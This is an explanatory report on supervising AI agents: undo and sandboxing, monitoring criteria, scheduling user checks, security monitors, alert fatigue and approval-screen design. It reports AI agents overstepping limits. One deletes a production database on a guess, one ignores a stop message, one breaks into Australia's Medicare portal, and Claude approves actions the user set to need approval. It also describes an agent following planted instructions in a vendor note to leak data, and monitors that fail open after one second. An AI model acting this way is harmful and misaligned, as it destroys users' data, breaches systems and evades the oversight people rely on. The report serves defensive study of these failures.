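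An undo lets the software restore the earlier state after an action has taken effect. Among the reports where the outcome was clear, 31% of the damage was easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% was at least partly permanent. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's original files until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so that the agent can inspect the effects of each command and reverse them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent saw the changes as part of the job, but the user could still reject them at the end.

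YoloFS can't make an agent forget a password, so it prompts the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. It can undo changes only on the user's computer. It could have restored the password backup in the folder-tidying experiment if the user had spotted the deletion during the final review. The PocketOS database was on Railway's servers, so YoloFS could not have restored it, though a prompt before the agent opened the file containing the token might have prevented the deletion.

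Pausing a session is most useful after the first sign of trouble. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, and sometimes make things worse while trying to fix it. The software running the agent has to enforce the pause, because an agent can ignore a typed message telling it to stop. The agent that deleted a researcher's inbox ignored such a message. But pausing can't recall a request the agent has already sent.

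If nobody is there to answer, a paused agent may wait indefinitely. Ending the session frees its resources and prevents further attempts, but may leave the job in a worse state than before, for example if a travel assistant has cancelled the old hotel and not yet booked the new one. Claude Code's newer approach, which refuses the action and lets an unattended session continue, avoids some of these problems but doesn't limit repeated attempts.

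### Why reversibility matters more than rarity

Rarity can help a detector find an action, but it doesn't determine how long a person has to respond. An assistant might take the rare step of creating a draft in an app it has never used before, and the user could still delete the draft a week later. Sending an email is routine, but usually nobody can take it back. A system that held only rare actions would interrupt the user about the draft and send the email without asking.

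With a $1 interruption, a possible $500 loss and a fully reliable user, the threshold for interrupting in the previous section was a 0.2% chance of danger. Now suppose that the user can undo the action with $5 of work, and notices the problem in time in 90% of cases. The expected loss from a dangerous action is then

0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $500 = $54.50

and the threshold rises to 1 / 54.50, or about 1.8%. The software can leave the user alone in many more cases. Of the remaining $54.50, $50 comes from the one case in ten that the user notices too late, so a clearer notice or a longer undo period would help more than an easier repair.

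Rarity is still useful for deciding which irreversible actions to hold. An assistant that held every email would be too annoying to use, but it could hold one that sends a passport scan to a new address. In the formula, rarity can raise the estimated chance of danger, while reversibility changes both the loss and the time available to prevent it.

Designers can't always tell from an action's name whether it can be reversed. At Railway, deleting a volume could be undone for 48 hours through one route but destroyed the volume immediately through another. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but a reviewer who saw only a request to delete a volume could easily have made the same guess.

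### How much monitoring an agent needs

Partnership on AI uses three criteria to judge how much "real-time failure detection" an agent needs: reversibility, the stakes (how serious a failure could be), and the agent's affordances (what its design enables it to do). Real-time failure detection is automated monitoring of an agent's behaviour as it happens, which flags anomalies and either halts the agent or brings in a person.

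| Criterion | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Uses sensitive personal or financial data, affects health or safety, or can change critical code | Writes CVs, summarises documents or schedules meetings |
| Reversibility | Transfers money, deletes or overwrites data, or sends messages | Works in a sandbox or test environment, or through outside services that allow some reversals |
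| Affordances | Chooses and combines tools as it goes, plans at length, or keeps memories between sessions | Follows predefined steps with predefined tools |

A travel assistant with a bank card and a mailbox is at the demanding end of all three criteria. The PocketOS agent is harder to classify because its job was in a test environment, which counts as reversible in the table, but a token on the computer let it reach the live system. Anyone applying the criteria therefore has to consider everything the agent can reach, including credentials that nobody meant to give it.

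The examples are only a rough guide. Scheduling counts as low-stakes, but cancelling a meeting with six guests could cause a lot of trouble. The criteria also aren't weighted, so they don't settle how closely to monitor an agent that handles medical data but can only write summaries. They do help developers decide where to spend money, which matters because Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

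### Scheduling checks during a long task

Even when every action can be undone, a late alert can waste a lot of work. If an assistant picks the wrong travel dates in step 2 and the user finds out in step 12, all the hotels and restaurants may be wrong too. In such cases, an alert is in time if it arrives before many later steps depend on the mistake.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of user checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, and six said that even though they could take control during the task, they were unsure when to look. When something went wrong, participants usually confirmed that the result was wrong, looked through the steps for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and then waited while it redid the work.

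The researchers' model calculates how long this sequence should take for each possible schedule. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step k. P(no error) is the product of the success rates of the steps between the checks, so two steps that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed 81% of the time. After an error at step m, the user has verified the steps before it, so the calculation continues from m − 1.

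Frequent checks add confirmation time, while infrequent ones make the user search further for errors and the agent redo more steps. The algorithm starts at the final step, where the user always checks the result, and works backwards to find the best place for the next check from every earlier point. The checks can be unevenly spaced, with an extra one at a difficult step and none during a series of reliable steps.

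Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and in the model each step had an assumed success rate of 87.5% to 93%. At those rates, only about a third of runs would finish without an error.

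Scheduled checks cut the average completion time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The checks reduced completion time by about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late errors. Participants spent more time on confirmations in total, but each confirmation was 38% quicker because they only had to consider the latest steps.

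The saving would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error, and extra checks mostly add time when there is no error to find. Participants' sense of which tasks were easy also didn't always match the agent's error rate. For example, they expected few checks on a shopping cart, where the agent often failed.

A schedule like this can't replace holding an irreversible action until the user approves it. The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can repair any error by redoing steps, so the schedule might let a payment go through in step 4 and place the next check with the user in step 6. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave compulsory checks before high-stakes actions to future work. In a trip-booking task, designers could schedule checks while the agent searches for and compares hotels, and always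 hold the payment for approval.

### Checks in the action's path and analysis of logs

Companies with many agents often send alerts to a security team instead of the user. Whether the team has to hurry depends on where the check takes place. Microsoft Defender, a group of security products, can check an action before it runs and supply records for later analysis.

Microsoft (2026) describes security checks for agents built in Copilot Studio, its tool for making custom agents. The checks decide whether to allow or block each action before it runs. According to Microsoft's documentation, if Defender finds a request suspicious, it blocks the tool call, tells the user and creates an alert for the security team. Because Defender has already blocked the action, the team doesn't need to read the alert right away to prevent it, but they may still need to move quickly if an attacker is trying other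 routes.

Whether Defender blocks a suspicious action or only records it depends on the settings. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, notes that the default protection rules are in audit mode, which records suspicious activity without blocking it, and recommends adding a rule in block mode that covers all agents. In audit mode, the team has to step in before the action finishes. A company that sees alerts in its portal could wrongly assume that Defender stopped the actions they describe.

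Checks in the path also have a deadline, because the agent is waiting. Copilot Studio sends an outside monitoring system the user's prompt, the conversation and the details of the planned tool call. According to Microsoft, if the system doesn't reply within one second, the agent treats the action as approved. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analysis service, reported the same one-second limit for Defender. This keeps agents working when the monitoring system is slow or broken, but leaves them unprotected at those times. The one-second limit also rules out asking a person during the check, since even the fastest median decision in the approval study took 16 seconds.

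Defender can also check coding agents such as Claude Code on employees' computers, though this feature was still in a test version in November 2026. It looks for prompt injection in the user's prompt, the tool call before it runs and the tool's response. Microsoft describes these as quick checks at fixed points rather than continuous monitoring. Checking the response can keep planted instructions from influencing the agent's next step, but can't reverse the call that fetched them. Nobody had planted instructions in the PocketOS case, so a check for prompt injection probably wouldn't have blocked the deletion.

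Log analysis is suited to problems that appear only across many actions. Scalzi describes how security teams can collect agents' records in Sentinel, Microsoft's log analysis service, and write their own detections. One detection might find an agent that copies a few customer records every hour through permitted requests. The team could then stop the agent before it copied the rest of the database. Like Google's log scanning, such a detection would come too late to stop a single payment.

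### Detecting an incident and telling those affected

The person who gets an alert may not be the one harmed. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

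OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff didn't read it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

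Detection therefore took up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited at least another 29 before telling the agency. Better detection would have shortened only the first delay. Faster notification would have let the agency fix the weakness sooner and check whether anyone else had used it, though it could not have stopped the agent in June. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, but others could still have used the weakness while the company reviewed its logs.

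OpenAI apologised on 29 September for the breach and for its response. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the company said the model was for internal use, was still in training and lacked the safeguards of its public products. Those safeguards might have prevented the breach, but their absence doesn't explain why the company took a month to send an email about an incident it had already found.

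In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Such a rule could shorten the 29-day delay, depending on when the notification period begins. If it begins only when a company discovers an incident, a company that doesn't look for incidents could comply without telling anyone.

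## Alert fatigue and what it does to approvals

A timely alert still fails if the person approves the action without taking in the warning. Alert fatigue is the decline in the attention people give to alerts as they receive more of them. People without alert fatigue can also approve dangerous actions, for example because the request leaves out important information, although discussions of AI agents often blame fatigue for careless approvals in general.

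### Fatigue and four neighbouring ideas

The idea of alert fatigue comes from hospitals. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, research has found that 86% to 99.5% of patient monitor alarms are false. Nurses in intensive care respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignore alarms or switch them off. The US Food and Drug Administration has attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue.

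Other studies count far fewer false alarms. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites 15.3% of alarms as false and 70.8% as valid. Different definitions may explain much of the gap, because a monitor can correctly report a drop in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds and needs no response. Similarly, most approval requests correctly report that an agent wants to run a command, but the command is harmless.

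Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, call alert fatigue a poorly defined concept and distinguish two mechanisms that could cause it. One is overload, from the amount and complexity of the work and the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly.

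Researchers who study security warnings call this desensitisation "habituation". It differs from overload, which a break may relieve, because a habituated person may click through a familiar box even on a quiet day. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2010 finding by Böhme and Köpsell that people accept consent boxes by rule of thumb if the boxes resemble familiar boilerplate. An agent's requests nearly always look familiar, since the box and its buttons can be the same whether the command lists a folder's contents or deletes the folder.

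The "cry wolf" effect is distrust after false alarms. Designers of alarm systems tend to set thresholds low to avoid missing anything, which produces many false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarises research in which false alarms lowered operators' trust and made them respond more slowly and less often. The effect isn't uniform, though. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. People who stop believing warnings about an agent are likely to approve more of its actions, because they need a reason to refuse and no longer see the warning as one.

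Over-reliance, by contrast, develops when automation works so well that people stop checking it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) traces this concern to Bainbridge, who pointed out in her 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" that automating routine work leaves people to supervise but deprives them of the practice they need to step in. Later studies found that people monitor reliable automation less closely.

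Finally, an attentive person may lack the information to judge a request. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. With agents, it may also be unclear from a command what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

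These causes call for different remedies.

| Cause | What led to the careless approval | Should fewer alerts help? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | The person has had too many alerts to consider properly | Yes |
| Habituation | The person has seen the same box many times | Yes, and so should a box that looks different |
| Cry wolf effect | Most earlier alerts were false | Only if the false ones are the ones that go |
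| Over-reliance | The agent has nearly always been right | No, and it could make things worse |
| Lack of information | The request leaves out what matters | No |

People can also ignore alerts without feeling tired. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians complained most about alerts that were irrelevant or badly timed. But one said of a system with ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Asking users whether they feel overwhelmed could miss those who have stopped reading the alerts.

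### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic published an experiment in August 2026 that tested whether people would catch a dangerous request. A research company recruited and paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval never ran anything dangerous.

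The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the model disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest of this table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

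Requiring both the testers and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where their review would have mattered most. They might have done better if the software had shown them only a few doubtful cases instead of every request.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Alert fatigue is a natural explanation. But the testers who clicked fastest may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests before the dangerous one appeared, in which case part of the drop reflects differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command.

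Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue built up during the session can't explain most of those approvals. The testers may have brought habits from their normal work, trusted the agent, failed to recognise the danger or not cared what happened in a test environment.

The decline also affects when software should interrupt. If an interruption costs $1 and a dangerous action could cost $500, asking a user who catches 17% of dangerous actions is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 1.2%. For a user who catches 5%, the threshold is 4%. Software that keeps asking at the same rate may therefore be useful early in the day but waste the user's time later.

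### How far the experiment can be trusted

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose by approving a dangerous command. A developer who approves the deletion of a real database may lose months of work. Developers also know which of their files matter. Both differences suggest that people would catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands in their own work. However, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

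Anthropic also had a product to promote, as it published the results when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The experiment suited auto mode in two ways. First, the commands were clearly dangerous, and reviewer models handle such cases best, whereas in the earlier tests of vague requests, reviewers approved most of the unauthorised actions. Second, the comparison left out harmless requests, so software that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

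These objections cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the ranking. If developers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still catch only 41% of them, less than half of auto mode's rate. Willison readily believed that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

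### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and argues that this suggests many click by reflex. The figure is weak evidence of that because most requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfectly attentive user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of requests, and one as inattentive as the testers would approve 99.99%. These rates are almost indistinguishable, and both are above 97%. If danger is that rare, real users must be refusing many harmless requests, perhaps because they would prefer a different approach. To measure attention, researchers have to know which requests were dangerous, as they did in the experiment.

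Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single actions. It does show that users don't approve everything they're shown. But a plan is a draft, and users may reject it just to ask for changes. Plans may also need correcting more often than commands do, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure attention either.

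Developers' own accounts suggest that they limit the attention they give to permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained, "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

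However, 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain wider privileges. This is sensible if dangerous requests look dangerous, but it won't help when a dangerous script looks harmless. People may also overestimate how careful they are. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers approved a command that was meant to be clearly dangerous.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a decline in scrutiny over months instead of within a single session. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% overall, while requests for changes halved. Comments per review were 22% lower in the latest tenth of reviews than in the earliest. Approvals of code written by people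 fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best. They argue that if reviewers' trust were justified, they would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. However, comments are a poor measure of inspection, because better code gets more approvals and gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

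### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops. The rise in sessions without approvals therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users become less careful.

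Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions are not a good measure of safety. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that new users approve actions individually partly because this was the default setting.

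Watching also works better for software than for most other tasks because people can test the result before releasing it. Users usually interrupt an agent after it has started an action, so a user who relied on watching would have had nine seconds to save the PocketOS database.

### Lapses that people do not notice

People often don't notice when they stop paying attention. Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some had deliberately checked less when little was at stake, while others realised only afterwards that they had accepted something without thinking. One said that seeing an AI cite an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

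The researchers then asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

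Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was barely higher when they succeeded, so asking a user "Are you sure?" would reveal little about whether they had succeeded.

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often chose a check that couldn't expose the problem, such as asking the agent to review its own work. Testing the billing code with a cancelled charge would also have missed the defect, whereas a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise it.

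Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured their pulse and breathing. Neither reliably showed who would find a defect, so software would have little basis for detecting inattentive supervisors from their eyes or pulse. Across all participants, those who fixed a defect seemed to shift their gaze less often. But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, one gaze measure showed the opposite pattern and the others showed no clear difference. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on successful tasks and 5.8 on unsuccessful ones, although some of the extra time must have been spent repairing the code.

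People may briefly become more careful after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so this is weak evidence that one success can make people less careful again.

Over-reliance and lack of skill fit these misses better than alert fatigue, which can't explain them because there was no long series of alerts. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Participants were reviewing finished code, so the study is better evidence about checking work afterward than about deciding whether to allow an action.

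### When users have turned the requests off

Damage reports show another way approval can fail. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request had not told the user enough to judge the action. A few reports had both problems.

Many of the 80 users therefore never saw a request that they could have refused. Zhong and colleagues attribute these users' decision to switch off the protection to the burden of answering hundreds of requests per session, which would make fatigue an indirect cause of what later went wrong. In a related case, a user disabled deletion protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code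 sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and many users write broad rules that have a similar effect.

The reports don't show how often approvals work, since few people publicly report harm that they prevented by denying a request. User review was also a factor in fewer reports than the other two factors that Zhong and colleagues examined: mistakes by the model (168 reports) and weaknesses in the software running the agent (218).

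One of their examples shows how an uninformative request can lead to a broad permission. A user asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. Codex requested approval for a script of several commands, with an option to stop requesting approval for the script's editing command. Choosing that option would have let Codex edit other files with that command without asking.

### Watching the agent's screen

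Someone who turns approvals off can still watch the agent work, but may notice less of everything else. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people doing web tasks alone and while supervising an agent. The websites contained dark patterns, designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data.

Supervisors tended to look only at what the agent was doing, which the researchers call attentional tunnelling. One participant let the agent choose an item and said, "I did not even see other ones." Supervisors said they had not noticed a dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% for people working alone. The difference is small, but the interviews support it. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, often missing something as the screen changed.

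Even so, supervision often led to better results. The share of people who avoided the trap rose for 10 of the 16 dark patterns, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. For the pre-ticked boxes, it rose from 33.3% to 80%. Tang and colleagues explain that supervisors often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They could avoid a trap this way without noticing it, but the task was left unfinished.

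### Asking less often, and what it costs

Many developers have responded to alert fatigue by having agents ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that approval requests fell by 84% when Claude Code could run commands inside a sandbox without asking. YoloFS, the file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, also reduces interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and it completed almost all the tasks either way.

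People may also pay more attention to the requests that remain. Tang and colleagues observed that participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, but those requests concerned purchases and other consequential steps. The poor results early in Anthropic's test sessions suggest that a short queue of requests isn't enough by itself.

If an agent rarely asks for approval, its user may lose track of the task. Automation researchers call this being "out of the loop". The more a system does, the less its supervisor understands its state and the harder it is to step in. Suppose an agent works alone for three hours and then asks permission to delete a storage volume. The user may not know why the volume exists or what the agent has been doing with it. Frequent requests give the user some chance to follow the work, though they don't guarantee understanding.

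Users' skills may also fade. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt "my coding skills are getting rusty" after leaving all the coding to AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between tasks. It also suggests software that flags low-quality approvals, and deliberate friction that makes users engage with the agent's output. These measures would use up some of the time saved by asking users for approval less often.

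One possible compromise is for users to approve a plan instead of each step, which replaces many requests with one and shows them where the work is heading. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people are willing to correct plans. But a plan can't cover problems that nobody expects. At PocketOS, a plan approved at the start would probably not have included the credentials problem or the deletion that followed.

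## What an approval request must show

A person who reads every request carefully can still approve a dangerous action if the request leaves out the fact that makes it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and says the outside auditor may receive "summary totals only". The agent reads planted instructions in a vendor's note and follows them, copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

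Suppose an agent asks to send an auditor a file containing data the user wanted to keep back. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. A careful user could check all three and still click "allow". In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of practitioners said they check the file named in a request and 25.2% said they check the command or title. Neither check would help here, and a break from earlier requests wouldn't either, because fatigue doesn't cause this mistake.

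### Local and cumulative violations

A reviewer can spot a local violation from the proposed call and its details alone, such as sending the report to someone the user had ruled out. To spot a cumulative violation, the reviewer must also connect the call to earlier events or to the data behind a file. The invoice case is cumulative because the rows entered the file several steps before the request.

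A cumulative violation doesn't have to be a collective anomaly, or unusual in any other way. If the agent sent the auditor raw rows every month, this would match the baseline but break the user's rule each time. Such a violation can also happen without an attacker, since an overeager agent might include the rows because an auditor could find them useful. The request would look the same as one caused by an attack.

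*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent answers two permitted questions about groups of taxpayers and the difference between the answers reveals one person's exact figure. For example, one total might cover 40 people and the other the same people except one. Both answers are totals, so a monitor would have to remember the first and work out what the two reveal together. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, finds that controls on individual steps address this kind of leak least.

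Sometimes neither the agent nor the user knows the deciding fact. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The human resources department has temporarily put a confidential staffing document in the folder, under the name "Team Reference Sheet". The researchers gave five models 60 similar risky requests, and the models broke company policy in 90% to 98% of them. Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced the overall rate from 95.3% to 40.7%, but the models still couldn't see which documents the rules covered. The prompt also told them not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably led to more violations. In the onboarding example, an approval request listing the file names would not have helped the user, but one showing who was allowed to read each file might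 have.

### Tracking what a file was built from

Software can show where a file's contents came from only if it has tracked their origin. In the system designed for the invoice case, a monitor records each tool call, its actual details and its effects. It ignores the agent's account, which may be wrong or misleading. The monitor uses these records to build a graph that shows which files the agent derived from others, where it copied them and who gained access.

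When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor applies this rule:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L(z) is the set of sources behind z, and under the rule the new file inherits at least all the sources of its inputs. If the agent reads the invoice rows and a price list before writing report.csv, the monitor counts both as sources, even if nothing from the price list ended up in the file. The rule is deliberately cautious because the monitor should not lose a source that did contribute.

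The method comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) dates to work by Denning in 1976. It works less well for language models than for ordinary programs, because a model can draw on everything in its context at once. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels become useless.

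*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents a tracker called Fides and acknowledges that such labelling may be too conservative. When *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested Fides on 140 cases in which no information had passed from the source to the agent's action, Fides wrongly flagged 94. More selective tracking can reduce these errors but may miss a real source. In one experiment, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels with a miss rate of 3.9%.

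Even perfect tracking of sources wouldn't be enough in the invoice case, because the permitted totals also come from the raw rows. The monitor also has to check that the agent produced the auditor's file by adding up the rows, as the user allowed, and not by copying them. Security researchers call a controlled exception like the one for totals "declassification".

File tracking also misses information that was never in a file the agent read. Wu and Gong give the example of a user who types confidential figures into the conversation and an agent that then puts them in an email. Their system looks for matching amounts and percentages instead.

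### Allowed, violation or unknown

Before a consequential action, the monitor works out what the action would do, given everything the agent has done so far, and compares this with the user's restriction. It returns one of three verdicts:

- Unknown, if the records are too incomplete to judge the action.
- Violation, if the records are complete enough and the action would break the restriction.
- Allowed, in all other cases.

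Suppose the agent creates report.csv by running a script, and the monitor can't detect which files the script opened. With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to either clear a file that nobody had checked or flag the agent without evidence. A third verdict, "unknown", lets the software show the user what information is missing.

Wu and Gong's system also has a third outcome, which is to ask the user for clarification when its records don't settle the matter. The invoice monitor blocked unknown cases in tests, but its designers suggest sending them to a person in future. Asking people about unclear cases seems a better use of their attention than asking about cases the software can already decide.

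### Four versions of the same request

The designers built an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, on top of this monitor. They compared it with three other screens in a study of 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, assigning 20 to each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
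|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| All of this, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the log screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The ledger quotes the user's restriction at the top. Below it are the file's history and the exact transfer the agent wants to make. Just above the buttons, a statement connects the history to the transfer: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and sending it would transfer it to the auditor. The screen doesn't label the transfer a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the restriction.

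Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The last step, from the log to the ledger, only reorganised the same facts, and its effect is uncertain. After accounting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that this step reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the step may have had no effect. The researchers also did not preregister the study (commit publicly to their analysis beforehand), which makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

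As the screens became more detailed, approvals fell by 30.8 points for unsafe requests and 5.9 points for harmless ones. General caution may therefore explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

Even with the ledger, participants approved 7 of 40 local violations, where the call itself showed the problem. They also approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps, the same number as with the log. If the rows had passed through two working files before reaching report.csv, one sentence might not have made the connection clear. The researchers suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation for such cases.

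The extra detail also takes time. Suppose a short request costs the user $1 of attention, the ledger costs $2, and a dangerous action would lose $500. In the study, the ledger raised the share of unsafe requests that people refused from 45.0% to 75.8%. Leaving aside the harmless requests that people wrongly refuse, the ledger is worth the extra dollar when the chance of danger is above

1 / (500 × 0.308) ≈ 0.65%

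Below that, the short request is the better choice. Designers could therefore save the full version for actions that look suspicious or are irreversible. But half the requests in the study were unsafe, and people who rarely see an unsafe request may read even a good screen less carefully.

Users should also know when the software is deciding for them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, even though the user had selected "Needs approval". A draft is usually harmless, but a user who expects to see every request could assume that the agent has done nothing if no request appears.

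### What the monitor misses

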